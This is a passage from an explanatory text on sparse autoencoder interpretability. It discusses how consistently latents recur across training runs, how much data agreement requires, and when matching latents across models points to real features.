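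The runs agreed less on which latents were active than on the latents' directions. For the same SAEs, Nelson and colleagues took the latents that were active in at least one of two runs and calculated the share active in both, which averaged 0.398. Since each run had 40 latents active at a time, two runs had about 23 in common on a typical input. AbsTopK raised the share to 0.631, but its sparse probing score was no better than TopK's (0.906 versus 0.909).

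Agreement also takes much more data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

Two runs can have low agreement even when both are correct. If a model has more features than the SAE has latents, each run could learn a different set of real features. A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of days, could also be split in several valid ways. The same paper cites earlier research in which the latents that changed between runs added little to the reconstruction and fell within stable groups of directions. In such cases, comparing the groups is more informative than comparing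 individual latents.

High agreement is not enough either, because training can lead every run to the same mistake. If every run learned the merged dictionary from the earlier parent and child example, the runs would have an agreement of 1 with one another but an MCC of only 0.854 with the true features. More data would not help, because the merged dictionary would still have a lower loss than the true one.

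Latents that match across SAEs from different models are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs of latents, roughly 8% of each dictionary, whose values had a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts. These matches could still reflect a mistake that both SAEs make, because both trained on the same texts. If a child feature never appears without its parent in those texts, that might lead both SAEs to merge the two.
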